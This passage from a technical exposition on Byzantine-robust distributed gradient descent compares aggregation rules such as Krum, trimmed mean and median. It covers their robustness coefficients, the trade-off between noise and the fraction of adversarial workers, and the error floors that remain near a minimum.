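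Comparing rows shows even more clearly that the coefficients depend partly on how each bound was proved. With 51 workers and f = 25, a trimmed mean that drops 25 values at each end keeps only the middle one, so it equals the median. Yet its published coefficient is 1,352, while the median's is 26. In a model with one parameter, the geometric median also equals the median, but its coefficient is 70,304.

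When nearly half the workers are adversaries, however, the median's condition is close to the best possible. Suppose each honest worker's error is −0.2σ with probability 25/26 and 5σ with probability 1/26, so the errors have mean zero and variance σ². If there are 26 honest workers and 25 adversaries who send huge positive numbers, the median is the highest honest value. In 64% of rounds, at least one honest worker has an error of 5σ, so the median is too high by about 3.1σ on average. That is enough to reverse a negative gradient once r exceeds about 0.10. The published condition guarantees safety when r is below 1/26, or about 0.038, so no proof could raise this limit by more than a factor of about 2.7.

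Minimum-diameter averaging has by far the lowest coefficients when there are many adversaries. Of all groups of n − f vectors, it averages the one whose two most distant members are closest together. Blanchard and colleagues had considered choosing a group this way but rejected it because it requires too much computation. With 51 workers and 24 adversaries, there are about 230 trillion groups to compare.

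The rule has a low coefficient because it averages the vectors in the group. At most f of these n − f vectors are false, and each lies at most twice the honest diameter (the largest distance between two honest vectors) from the honest vector it displaces. The average therefore moves by at most 2f/(n − f) times the honest diameter. The published coefficient is twice the square of this factor. It would be correct if the expected squared diameter were 2σ², but that is the expected squared distance between two given honest vectors, and the diameter is the largest of all such distances.

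The example with errors of −0.2σ and 5σ shows that the published condition can fail. Suppose the gradient is −5σ, so that r = 0.04, well within the limit of 0.135 for 25 adversaries. Honest workers usually send −5.2σ and occasionally send 0. In the 64% of rounds when at least one of them sends 0, the honest diameter is 5.2σ, and all 25 adversaries send a number just below 5.2σ. They form the tightest group together with one honest 0, and the group's average is about 5σ. In the other rounds the rule returns −5.2σ. Its average output over all rounds is about 1.3σ, which has the opposite sign to the gradient.

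Bounding the squared diameter by a sum over the honest workers gives a safe coefficient of 8f²/(n − f), which is n − f times the published one. For f = 24, the safe coefficient is about 171, slightly higher than the 154 that the shorter argument gives for Krum. The published coefficient is nearly right when a model has many parameters with roughly independent noise, because all honest vectors are then about √2 σ apart and the largest distance is close to the typical one.

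Multi-Krum, a variant that averages the m vectors with the lowest scores, wastes less of the honest workers' computation than Krum. Damaskinos and colleagues extended Krum's proof to every m up to n − f − 2. The coefficient in their lemma has m in the denominator, but their proof gives n − 2f − 2 instead. With 51 workers, 24 adversaries and m = 25, the coefficient is about 1,300 in the lemma and 31,206 in the proof. The proof therefore supports only the stricter condition, which uses the larger coefficient.

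### Head counts are a separate requirement

The last column of the table limits the number of adversaries regardless of the noise, so larger batches do not relax it. Meeting this limit does not guarantee that the noise condition holds. With 51 workers, Krum's limit allows at most 24 adversaries, and its noise condition is strictest at that number.

No rule can tolerate f adversaries among fewer than 2f + 1 workers. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) proves this with two equal groups of workers, one whose data favour the answer −1 and one whose data favour +1. Because either group might be the honest one, the server would have to return a number close to both −1 and +1, which is impossible however much data each group has.

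Krum's requirement of 2f + 3 workers is stricter because of how Krum counts neighbours. With n = 2f + 1, each vector has only f − 1 neighbours, so if there are at least two adversaries, they can all send the same vector, however distant, and each copy scores zero. With n = 2f + 2, each vector has f neighbours, so a false vector must have at least one honest neighbour, and a distant false vector gets a high score. Krum's error is therefore bounded at 2f + 2. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether their requirement was the lowest possible, and it is one worker too high. Their proof requires the extra worker because it allows a false vector f false neighbours, when only f − 1 other false vectors exist.

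Bulyan needs about twice as many workers because it filters the vectors twice. It first uses Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f − 2 vectors. Then, in each coordinate, it averages the n − 4f − 2 selected values closest to their median. All f false vectors might be selected, so honest vectors are guaranteed a majority only if n − 2f − 2 is at least 2f + 1, which means n ≥ 4f + 3. With 51 workers, Bulyan can tolerate at most 12 adversaries, in which case it selects 25 vectors and keeps one value in each coordinate.

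The second filter addresses a weakness in distance-based rules that El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) reported in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*. In a model with d = 1,000,000 parameters and independent noise of standard deviation s in each, an honest vector is typically about 1,000 times s from the true gradient. A distance-based rule can therefore accept an adversary's vector that is equally far from the gradient but has all of its error in one coordinate. Bulyan reduces the error an adversary can introduce in a single coordinate by a factor of order √d. Its noise condition is the same as Krum's, so it does not reflect this improvement.

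### How the number of parameters enters

The number of parameters, d, does not appear in any of the table's coefficients but enters through σ², which sums the noise over all coordinates. The squared length of the gradient is also a sum over coordinates, so a larger model does not necessarily have a higher r. The ratio rises when the noise is spread over many coordinates and the gradient is concentrated in a few.

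Suppose a model has a million parameters, and the gradient is 1 in 100 coordinates and 0 in the others, so ‖g‖² = 100. If the noise has a variance of 0.01 in every coordinate, then σ² = 10,000 and r = 100. The ratio would be 0.01 if it counted only the 100 coordinates with a nonzero gradient. The published condition gives the coordinate-wise median no guarantee here. Yet with 25 adversaries among 51 workers, the median's bias in any coordinate is at most √26 × 0.1, or about 0.51, too small to reverse a gradient of 1. Clause (i) therefore holds at this point, because errors in coordinates with zero gradient do not affect the inner product. Those errors still move the model, though, and the gradient in those coordinates may not stay at zero.

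Noise that workers add on purpose makes the dependence on d explicit. In *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, Guerraoui and colleagues study workers that add random noise to each coordinate so that a curious server cannot infer their data. Each worker first shortens its gradients to a maximum length C. The added noise then has a total variance of

8dC² log(1.25/δ) / (ε²b²),

where b is the batch size, and smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. The expected gradient is no longer than C, so r is at least 8d log(1.25/δ)/(ε²b²), even if the gradients have no other noise. To keep r below a fixed threshold, the batch has to grow in proportion to √d. For an image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, they estimate that each worker would need more than 5,000 examples per step.

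They also trained a classifier with only 69 parameters, using minimum-diameter averaging and 11 workers, up to 5 of which were adversarial. Training succeeded with a batch size of 50 under either the privacy noise or the attacks alone, but it needed a batch size of 500 to succeed under both.

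## The largest fraction of adversaries a given noise level allows

The published thresholds depend on the proofs as much as on the rules. Separating the two requires a measure of error that depends only on the rule, and a lower bound on that error that holds for every rule. Together they show that the fraction of adversaries f/n must be below 1/(2 + r) to guarantee progress in every round.

### The robustness coefficient

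Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced the measure that most recent proofs use. Let S be any n − f of the n received vectors, with mean m and variance V, where V is their average squared distance from m. A rule with output R has robustness coefficient κ if

‖R − m‖² ≤ κV

for every possible list of vectors and every choice of S. The inequality has to hold for every S because the server does not know which n − f vectors are honest. If some κ satisfies it, so does any larger number, and different papers have therefore given the same rule different coefficients. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, removed this ambiguity by defining the coefficient as the smallest number that works. The symbol κ has that meaning below.

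The definition assumes nothing about where the honest vectors come from, whereas Krum's theorem requires them to be independent and share a distribution.

Suppose first that each honest worker sends the exact gradient of the loss on its own data. Then m is the exact gradient of the average honest loss Q, and V = r‖m‖². Substituting the bound on R into the descent inequality gives, for a learning rate γ of at most 1/L,

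Q(x − γR) ≤ Q(x) − (γ/2)(1 − κr)‖m‖².

The loss is sure to fall if κr is below 1. At κr = ½, the guaranteed reduction is half what it would be if the server averaged only the honest vectors.

With random noise, m differs from the true gradient in any one round but equals it on average. The bias of R is therefore the average of R − m, and its length is at most √κ σ. If this bound is less than ‖∇Q(x)‖, which is again the condition κr < 1, then a short enough step lowers the expected loss, by the argument for biased gradients. So κ plays the same role as the coefficient η² in Krum's theorem, and the two can be compared directly.

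### Eight zeros and two ones

Ruan and colleagues remark that a coefficient of zero would be ideal, since the server would then recover the honest mean exactly. But Allouah and colleagues prove that no rule has a coefficient below f/(n − 2f), because false vectors can look just like honest outliers.

Suppose the model has one parameter and the server receives n − f zeros and f ones. One possibility is that all the ones are false. The honest workers then agree unanimously on 0, their variance is zero, and the definition requires the rule to return exactly 0. The other possibility is that the ones are honest and f of the zeros are false. The honest workers then consist of n − 2f zeros and f ones, with a mean of f/(n − f) and a variance of f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The server receives the same list in both cases, so it returns 0 in both. In the second case its squared error is f²/(n − f)², and dividing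 by the variance gives

κ ≥ f/(n − 2f).

With n = 10 and f = 2, the list has eight zeros and two ones. If the ones come from honest workers, the eight honest workers have a mean of 2/8 = 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875, so r = 0.1875/0.0625 = 3. The squared error of the output 0 is 0.0625, a third of the variance, so κ is at least 1/3. At κ = 1/3, the product κr is exactly 1. The true gradient is 0.25, but the server takes no step because the output is 0.

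The rule could hedge by returning a value in between, such as 0.125. If the ones are honest, the squared error falls to a twelfth of the variance. But if the ones are false, the model moves even though every honest worker sent zero. Two adversaries out of ten could therefore push the model away from a point where every honest gradient is exactly zero. If they sent 1,000 instead of 1, a rule that scales with its inputs would return 125. No finite κ covers such a rule, because its error is positive even when the honest gradients have zero variance.

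A designer who knows the noise level in advance could limit this damage by hedging only when the disputed values are small. The definition of κ excludes that rule too, but this does not prove the rule useless. A symmetrical example shows that no rule can guarantee progress, even if the noise level is known. Suppose two workers send −1, six send 0 and two send 1. Either the pair at −1 or the pair at 1 may be false, so the honest mean is either 0.25 or −0.25. Since r = 3 in both cases, knowing the noise level does not help tell them apart. Any output is at least 0.25 away from one of the two means. Returning 0 makes no progress in either case, and any other number has the wrong sign in one of them. Choosing the output at random does not help, because its average is also either 0 or a number with the wrong sign in one case.

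For general n and f, the same list with f workers at each end gives an error of at least f/(n − f) in one of the two cases, which implies the same bound f/(n − 2f). This version of the proof does not use the case where the honest workers agree perfectly, so it also applies to hedging rules.

### The trade-off between noise and adversaries

Progress is certain if κr < 1, and κ is at best f/(n − 2f). Even the best rule therefore needs r < (n − 2f)/f = n/f − 2, which can be rearranged as

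f/n < 1/(2 + r).

There must be more than 1 + r honest workers for each adversary (h/f > 1 + r).

| r | f/n must be below | Honest workers per adversary | Most adversaries among 51 | Most adversaries among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | more than 1 | 25 | 499 |
| 1 | 33.3% | more than 2 | 16 | 333 |
| 2 | 25% | more than 3 | 12 | 249 |
| 10 | 8.3% | more than 11 | 4 | 83 |
| 100 | 0.98% | more than 101 | 0 | 9 |

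When the honest vectors vary a lot, their mean may come entirely from a few of them while the rest are zero. If a share p of the honest workers send 1 and the others send 0, then r = (1 − p)/p, so 1 + r = 1/p. At r = 100, one honest worker in 101 may account for the whole mean. An equal number of adversaries can send the exact opposite of what that group sends, and the server then cannot tell which group is honest.

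The familiar limit of one half applies only at r = 0, where all the honest vectors are identical and any majority is enough to identify them. For honest workers with different data, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) proved a limit of the same form, 1/(2 + B²), in *Robust Distributed Learning*.

The trade-off describes what a server can guarantee in one round against the worst possible honest vectors, so exceeding the limit means only that some combination of honest and false vectors would stop progress in that round. Zeros and ones are an unusually bad case, and the adversaries need the honest outliers to lie on the right side and in the right number. Suppose that eight honest workers send normally distributed values and two adversaries send huge negative numbers. A trimmed mean that drops two values at each end then averages the six lowest honest values, which lie about 0.38σ below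 the true gradient on average. The average step still points the right way until r reaches about 7, although the guarantee for two adversaries among ten ends at 3. A run can also pass through rounds with r above the limit and recover later.

### Which rules reach the limit

Allouah and colleagues derived coefficients for the standard rules. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) lists them with their constants. Bareilles and colleagues have since lowered the constant for Krum from 6 to (√2 + 1)², or about 5.83. Their version of Krum counts one more neighbour than the original, which makes it robust whenever n exceeds 2f. The table gives the published values for 51 workers.

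| Rule | Published coefficient | f = 12 | f = 20 | f = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 3.9 | 31 | 432 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 8.3 | 32 | 324 |
| Geometric median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 8.3 | 32 | 324 |
| Krum | 5.83(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 8.4 | 16 | 52 |
| Limit for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.44 | 1.8 | 8 |

These are upper bounds, and none of them equals the limit. For the trimmed mean, the gap comes entirely from the proof, because a sharper argument shows that the rule's coefficient is exactly f/(n − 2f). *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (November 2026) still gives the factor of 6 and calls the rule order-optimal, meaning optimal up to a constant.

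In each coordinate, the lowest of the n − 2f values that the rule keeps is number f + 1 in sorted order. At most f of the first f + 1 values are false, so at least one is honest, and the lowest kept value is no lower than the lowest honest value. In the same way, the second-lowest kept value is no lower than the second-lowest honest value, and so on. The trimmed mean is therefore at least the mean of the n − 2f lowest honest values and, by symmetry, at most the mean of the n − 2f highest honest values.

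Suppose the n − 2f lowest honest values have a mean that is a distance a below the mean of all the honest values. The other f honest values must then lie a(n − 2f)/f above it on average to balance them. The distance between these two groups alone contributes

[(n − 2f)a² + f(a(n − 2f)/f)²] / (n − f) = a²(n − 2f)/f

to the variance V. Hence a² is at most V times f/(n − 2f), and the same holds on the upper side. Adding up the coordinates, as Allouah and colleagues do in one of their lemmas, extends the bound to vectors with any number of parameters.

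So the trimmed mean, which researchers have used since 2018, attains the limit. With 24 adversaries among 51 workers, its coefficient is 8, while the published formula gives 432. Chen and colleagues relied on that formula in 2025 when they wrote, mistakenly, that the trimmed mean's coefficient does not match the limit.

If the rule drops t values at each end, where t is at least f, the same steps give a coefficient of t/(n − f − t). With an odd number of workers, the median is the case t = (n − 1)/2, so its coefficient is (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1). For 51 workers, the median's coefficient is 1.8, 4.2 and 12.5 at the three values of f in the table. A list of 26 zeros and 25 ones attains this coefficient if honest workers sent all the ones.

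Bareilles and colleagues use the same list to show that Krum's coefficient is at least this large, because Krum returns 0 there too. Krum's coefficient for 24 adversaries therefore lies between 12.5 and 52. For Multi-Krum with n − f selected vectors, they prove a lower bound of 4f/(n − 2f), four times the limit, when n exceeds 3f. Their example is the symmetrical list above with the false vectors moved slightly closer to zero. Multi-Krum then discards the honest outliers and averages the false vectors with the zeros, so its output is as far from zero as the honest mean but on the other side.

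### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Krum returns a single worker's vector, so its coefficient stays near 1 even when there are few or no adversaries, while f/(n − 2f) goes to zero. This weakness does not depend on Krum's proof, and the median has it too. As a remedy, Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour mixing. Before applying the aggregation rule, the server replaces each received vector with the average of the n − f vectors closest to it, counting the vector itself.

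With ten workers and two adversaries who send distant vectors, the eight nearest vectors to any honest one are the eight honest vectors. Mixing turns all of them into the exact honest mean, and Krum then returns it. Adversaries can influence the result only by sending vectors close enough to the honest ones to enter their averages, which limits how much each can contribute. If a rule has coefficient κ, Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing gives it a coefficient of at most

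8f(κ + 1)/(n − f).

When f is a small fraction of n, the bound with mixing is small even if κ is not. With one adversary among 51 workers, mixing lowers Krum's upper bound from 5.9 to 1.1. Because of the factor of 8, this advantage shrinks quickly as f grows. With four adversaries the bound only falls from 6.4 to 5.0, and with five or more it is higher with mixing than without. Mixing doesn't improve the trimmed mean's theoretical bound at any f, since the lemma gives a coefficient of 8f/(n − 2f), eight times the one it already has.

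In practice, mixing improved accuracy a great deal. Allouah and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 17 workers, four of them adversarial, and gave the honest workers very different mixtures of digits. Mixing raised the lowest accuracy across five attacks from 10% to 70% for Krum and from 27% to 79% for the trimmed mean. A rule with the best possible κ can therefore be much worse than another on the vectors that occur in a real run. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis would explain the improvement, which their worst-case bound cannot.

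Mixing compares every pair of vectors, so its computation grows with the square of the number of workers. Dahan and Levy (2024), in *Fault Tolerant ML*, propose a faster method in which the server runs any robust rule, then averages the n − f received vectors closest to the result. This has a guarantee of the same order and takes little more computation than an ordinary average. The robust rule's result only has to be roughly right, because the averaging then recovers most of the precision that a rule like Krum loses by returning one vector.

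### The best thresholds beside Krum's

Dividing 1 by a coefficient gives the value that r must stay below. For 51 workers, the best possible thresholds are far higher than those in the 2017 theorem:

| f | Best possible | Krum, 2026 bound | Krum, 2017 theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 0.17 | 0.0098 |
| 12 | 2.25 | 0.12 | 0.0018 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.061 | 0.00035 |
| 24 | 0.125 | 0.019 | 0.000032 |

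With 24 adversaries, the 2017 condition is about 3,900 times stricter than necessary. A factor of about 600 comes from the proof, since the 2026 bound applies to nearly the same rule. Some of the remaining factor of 6.6 is due to Krum itself. Krum's coefficient is at least 12.5, so no proof could raise its threshold above 0.08, while the trimmed mean reaches a threshold of 0.125.

The difference affects how large the mini-batches must be. If a gradient computed on one example has r = 10, the trimmed mean needs 5 examples per worker with 12 adversaries and 81 with 24, while the 2017 theorem requires thousands and hundreds of thousands, respectively.

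The best thresholds still fall as the number of adversaries, f, grows. Raising f from 12 to 24 makes the condition 18 times stricter, compared with 57 times in the 2017 theorem. A better proof or rule therefore cannot remove all of this dependence on f.

### Preparing for adversaries who never come

An operator has to choose f before knowing how many workers are adversarial, and often none are. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) showed that the worst-case error without any attack grows with the number of adversaries a rule can tolerate.

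The list of eight zeros and two ones shows why. Suppose that all ten workers are honest this time, so the mean is 0.2 and the variance is 0.16. A rule that tolerates two adversaries must return 0, because the two ones might come from adversaries, in which case every honest worker sent 0. Its squared error is 0.04, a quarter of the variance. With n − f zeros and f ones, the same calculation gives an error coefficient of at least f/(n − f). Here r is 4, and training makes no progress even though there are no adversaries, while the ordinary average would have returned the correct gradient.

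For a rule that tolerates 25 adversaries among 51 workers, the coefficient is at least 25/26, or about 0.96. If the server used the vector of one honest worker picked at random, the expected squared error would equal the variance, a coefficient of 1. In the worst case, a rule that tolerates the largest possible minority of adversaries therefore loses almost all the precision gained by having 51 workers instead of one.

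Chen and colleagues extended the result to rules prepared for more adversaries than are present. If a rule can tolerate t adversaries and f workers are actually false, its coefficient is at least t/(n − f − t). They show that a combination of Krum and nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a factor of 84 of this. The trimmed mean attains it exactly, by the argument above. With 51 workers, its coefficients are:

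| Values dropped at each end | No false workers | 12 false workers | 24 false workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 0 | unbounded | unbounded |
| 12 | 0.31 | 0.44 | unbounded |
| 24 | 0.89 | 1.6 | 8 |

Underestimating f does much more harm than overestimating it. Dropping 24 values when only 12 workers are false raises the coefficient from 0.44 to 1.6. Dropping 12 when 13 are false lets one extreme value into the average, and the adversary can make that value as large as it likes. Chen and colleagues conclude that an operator should never underestimate f but should keep any overestimate small.

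The extra error without an attack is also a worst case. It occurs when a minority of honest workers send gradients far to one side of the rest, as with the skewed distribution whose median differs from its mean. Symmetric noise does not bias the median this way, and the median of 51 normally distributed values has an expected squared error only about one and a half times that of their average.

### More workers do not remove the error

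Without adversaries, the average of h independent gradients has an expected squared error of σ²/h, which goes to zero as workers are added. With a fixed fraction of adversaries, no rule achieves this in a single round. Karimireddy and colleagues state the limit in terms of δ = f/n and a bound ρ² on the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. For independent vectors from one distribution, ρ² can be as low as 2σ². They adapt a result from robust statistics to show that every rule has an expected squared error of order δρ² on some distribution, however large n is.

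The symmetrical list also explains this bound if its values are random. In this version, each honest worker sends 1 with a probability slightly below f/h and 0 otherwise. The adversaries send as many −1s as the honest workers would if the distribution were its mirror image, with −1 in place of 1. If the true distribution is the mirror image, the adversaries send 1s instead. When n is large, the server receives about the same mixture in both cases, but the true mean is close to f/h in the first and −f/h in the second. Having ten times as many workers would make the proportions more precise, but both distributions would still fit them equally well.

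The squared error in one of the cases is at least about σ² · δ/(1 − 2δ), the same coefficient as for fixed vectors chosen by hand. The trade-off f/n < 1/(2 + r) therefore also holds when all honest workers draw from the same data, if the number of workers is large.

Karimireddy and colleagues write their bound as δρ² with a constant of 1, which is about twice as large as it needs to be when adversaries are few. With δ = 0.1 and many workers, the trimmed mean's squared error is at most about 0.125σ², or 0.0625ρ², compared with their 0.1ρ². Their bound still has the right order of magnitude, which affects how useful extra workers are. If a tenth of the workers are adversarial, the bias they can cause may reach about 0.35σ, and adding workers does not reduce it if that fraction stays the same. Halving σ² at every worker halves the squared error.

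## Why the condition fails near a minimum, and the error that remains

The gradient is zero at a minimum, but the noise usually is not, so every ratio condition fails there no matter how accurate the workers are. A proof that imposes such a condition at every point covers only problems in which the noise also disappears wherever the gradient is zero. In other problems, adversaries can keep the model some distance from the minimum for as long as training runs.

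### What Krum's convergence theorem proves

Blanchard and colleagues prove that if the server uses Krum, the gradient converges to zero with probability one. Most of their assumptions are mild. The loss is smooth and never negative, the learning rates have an infinite sum but their squares a finite one, and the moments of the honest gradients do not grow too fast. Far from the origin, the gradient must also point roughly away from it, so that descent keeps the parameters in a bounded region. The remaining assumption, number (iv) in their list, is the ratio condition. For some fixed angle α below 90° and for every x,

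ησ(x) ≤ ‖∇Q(x)‖ sin α,

where σ²(x) is the noise variance at x. Wherever the gradient is zero, σ(x) must be zero too.

The proof needs this assumption for clause (i) of resilience, which ensures that the average step points downhill. Without the assumption, adversaries may reverse the average step near a minimum, and the rest of the proof fails.

In a comment after the theorem, Blanchard and colleagues point out that adversaries can exploit the noise wherever the gradient is shorter than ησ. They therefore interpret the theorem as showing that the model reaches "a basin around points where the gradient is small", meaning at most ησ. The theorem doesn't prove this, because it concludes that the gradient goes to zero and its assumptions exclude the noisy minima that the comment describes. They also exclude the example with the data points 4 and 6, because σ is 1 at the minimum x = 5.

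The same method proves part of the interpretation. Suppose assumption (iv) holds wherever the gradient is longer than some g₀, and also everywhere far from the origin. While the model stays where the gradient is longer than g₀, each step lowers the expected loss by at least a fixed multiple of the learning rate, apart from terms with a finite sum. The learning rates have an infinite sum, so if the model stayed there forever, the expected loss would eventually become negative, which is impossible. The model must therefore enter the region of small gradients and return whenever it leaves.

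This does not mean that the model ends up close to a minimum. On a long slope where the gradient is always shorter than ησ, the theorem does not rule out adversaries pushing the model uphill the whole way. The region can be very large. With 51 workers, 12 of them adversaries, η is about 23.5, so the region in the example stretches from −18.5 to 28.5, although every data point is 4 or 6. With the trimmed mean's coefficient of 0.44 in place of η², it would stretch only from about 4.3 to 5.7.

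### The ratio condition and the error floor

A rule with robustness coefficient κ guarantees progress while κr < 1. If all honest workers draw from the same data and the noise variance is σ² everywhere, this is the same as

κσ² < ‖∇Q(x)‖².

In this form, the inequality guarantees that training makes progress until the gradient's length falls to √κ σ. The ratio condition therefore fails exactly where the model reaches the error floor.

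Adding up the descent inequality over T steps with a fixed learning rate γ of at most 1/L shows that the average of ‖∇Q(x)‖² over the run is, in expectation, at most

2(Q(x₀) − Q*)/(γT) + 2Lγ(κ + 1/h)σ² + κσ²,

where x₀ is the starting point, Q* is the lowest possible loss and h is the number of honest workers. Longer training shrinks the first term, and a lower learning rate shrinks the second. Neither affects the third term, κσ², which is the floor. This differs from the floor of ordinary SGD with a fixed learning rate, which is proportional to γ and therefore disappears as γ goes to zero.

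The bound limits the average over the run, so it does not guarantee that the last gradient is small. For a μ-strongly convex loss, a similar calculation shows that the model's typical distance from the minimum falls to at most about √κ σ/μ by the end of the run.

### Twenty workers on a parabola

In the example with the data points 4 and 6, the loss is a parabola, σ is 1 and the gradient is as long as the distance from the minimum, so the floor for that distance is √κ. With 20 workers and the best possible coefficient, f/(n − 2f), the floor depends on the number of adversaries as follows:

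| f | Best κ | r must be below | Guaranteed distance from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 8 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 0.22 | 2.12 |

Increasing the number of adversaries from two to eight multiplies κ by 16 and the distance by four. With eight, the guarantee is worse than what the server could achieve without training, because taking a single data point as its answer would give x = 4 or 6, only 1 away from the minimum.

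The floor is an upper limit on the remaining error, and the adversaries may not be able to reach it. Suppose the server uses a trimmed mean, learning rates of 1/t, and two adversaries who always send huge negative numbers. The rule discards these two numbers and the two highest honest ones, then averages the other 16. This average is too low by 0.125, so x settles at 5.125, about a third as far from the minimum as the guarantee allows. With eight adversaries, the rule averages the four lowest of 12 honest values. In 93% of rounds, all four come from workers that drew the data point 6, so x settles at about 5.95 and the other half of the data has almost no effect on the model.

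Skewed noise helps the adversaries. If an honest worker's error is 2.83 with probability 1/9 and −0.354 otherwise, the variance is still 1, but two adversaries can hold the model about 0.25 from the minimum. The distance would be the full 0.35 if exactly two honest workers had the large error in every round, because the trimmed mean would discard both. With independent noise, the number of large errors varies, and in some rounds a few remain in the average.

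### When the noise depends on the gradient

Proofs in this field make different assumptions about how the noise changes during training. A single formula covers the three main ones:

σ²(x) ≤ σ₀² + M‖∇Q(x)‖².

Here σ₀² limits the variance at a minimum, and M limits how fast the variance may grow with the squared gradient. Putting this into the condition κσ²(x) < ‖∇Q(x)‖² shows that training is sure to make progress while

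(1 − κM)‖∇Q(x)‖² > κσ₀².

| Assumption | σ₀² and M | Guarantee for a rule with coefficient κ |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded variance | M = 0 | Error floor of κσ₀² |
| Variance that may grow with the gradient | both positive | Error floor of κσ₀²/(1 − κM), if κM < 1 |
| Variance that vanishes with the gradient | σ₀² = 0 | Exact convergence, if κM < 1 |

The floors in the table are for the squared gradient. With ordinary averaging and no adversaries, SGD converges under all three assumptions if the learning rates decrease suitably. Robust rules converge exactly only under the third, and only if the variance is small enough compared with the squared gradient.

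*Fast and Faster Convergence of SGD for Over-Parameterized Models* (2018) calls the last assumption the strong growth condition. It limits the expected squared length of a stochastic gradient to at most a constant ρ times the squared length of the true gradient, so r is at most ρ − 1 everywhere. Krum's assumption (iv) is the same condition with a very small constant. With 51 workers and 12 adversaries, M must be below 0.0018.

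Noise can vanish at the minimum if the model is flexible enough to fit every example perfectly, which researchers call interpolation. One set of parameters then minimizes the loss on every example, so every example's gradient is zero there. But this doesn't limit how fast the noise shrinks as the parameters approach the minimum. *Localize, Restart, Accelerate* (2026), which studies strong growth for a broader class of losses, describes exact interpolation as a special case that motivates strong growth, not as equivalent to it. Its proof that interpolation leads to strong growth also requires a limit on how much gradients differ between examples.

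Even strong growth may not be enough for a robust rule to converge. Suppose a tenth of the examples have the loss ½(x − 5)², and the rest have zero loss for every x. The model x = 5 fits all of them. A worker that draws one example sends x − 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so r is 9 everywhere except at x = 5. Averaging brings the model to 5. If the server instead takes the median of 20 workers, the median is almost always zero, so the model barely moves even if every worker is honest. A trimmed mean that drops the two largest and two smallest values does better. Its guarantee against two adversaries ends at r = 8, but even if they send huge vectors pointing the wrong way, the model still moves towards 5 at about a quarter of the normal speed.

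It is less clear how often real models meet the assumption. *Aiming towards the minimizers* (Liu, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2023) places deep learning in or close to the interpolation regime, where a model has many more parameters than training examples. A model that nearly fits every example would have a small σ₀² and therefore a low floor. Language models are a less convincing case. The 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet used about 15 training tokens per parameter. Most passages could also continue in more than one way, so no model can predict every next word with certainty, and some noise remains at the minimum.

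### Upper and lower bounds from 2026

In April 2026, Ruan and colleagues published an analysis of robust SGD under bounded noise that also allows honest workers to hold different data. If each worker sends only its latest gradient, the average squared gradient falls towards a floor of order

κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²).

G and B measure how much the honest workers' exact gradients differ, and both are zero if all workers draw from the same data. The distance to the floor shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. In their theorem, the constant in front of the floor is close to 1 when the learning rate is small, which agrees with the κσ² derived above. The factor 1 − κB² arises for the same reason as 1 − κM, since B² also describes disagreement that grows with the squared gradient. Worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients, removes the σ² term.

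Ruan and colleagues call the floor unavoidable and prove a lower bound to support this. Their construction has two workers, both honest. In its simplest version, the true gradient is μx and each worker sends either μx + σ or μx − σ, with equal probability. They choose an aggregation rule that makes the largest error a coefficient of κ permits. It returns the mean of the two numbers minus √κ times their standard deviation.

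If both workers have the same error, the standard deviation is zero and the rule returns the mean. If their errors differ, which happens half the time, it returns the mean minus √κ σ, so its output is too low by √κ σ/2 on average. The model settles where the true gradient equals √κ σ/2, so the squared gradient is κσ²/4, a quarter of the upper bound.

When κB² is close to 1, this construction no longer matches the upper bound. The upper bound then grows without limit, but the squared gradient in the construction never exceeds κσ². Using many honest workers closes the gap. The variance of their vectors is then nearly the same in every round, about σ² + G² + B²‖∇Q(x)‖² if their data differ as much as the assumption allows. A rule that always errs by √κ times the standard deviation, in the same direction, brings the model to the point where

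‖∇Q(x)‖² = κ(σ² + G² + B²‖∇Q(x)‖²).

Solving for the squared gradient gives exactly κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²). Ruan and colleagues are therefore right that the bound is tight.

However, no one would use such a rule, because it requires knowing which workers are honest, and a server with that information could just average their vectors. The lower bound shows that no better guarantee can follow from κ alone, but a particular rule may do better than this guarantee. In the example with 20 workers, two adversaries and the data points 4 and 6, the trimmed mean has a κ of 0.125, yet the attack with huge negative numbers leaves a squared gradient of only about 0.016.

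The lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues for methods without memory is better evidence that real aggregation rules have an error floor. The bound is of the same order as κσ² for the trimmed mean, unless adversaries make up nearly half of the workers.

### The floor in an experiment

Wu, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks*, studied the floor for the geometric median. For strongly convex losses and workers with the same data, they prove that the expected squared distance from the minimum falls to at most

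4C²σ²/μ², where C = 2(n − f)/(n − 2f).

This floor does not depend on the learning rate. For the parabola with 20 workers, the formula gives a distance of 4.5 with two adversaries and 12 with eight. With one parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, whose coefficient is 1 with two adversaries and 3 with eight, so the true guaranteed distances are 1 and about 1.7.

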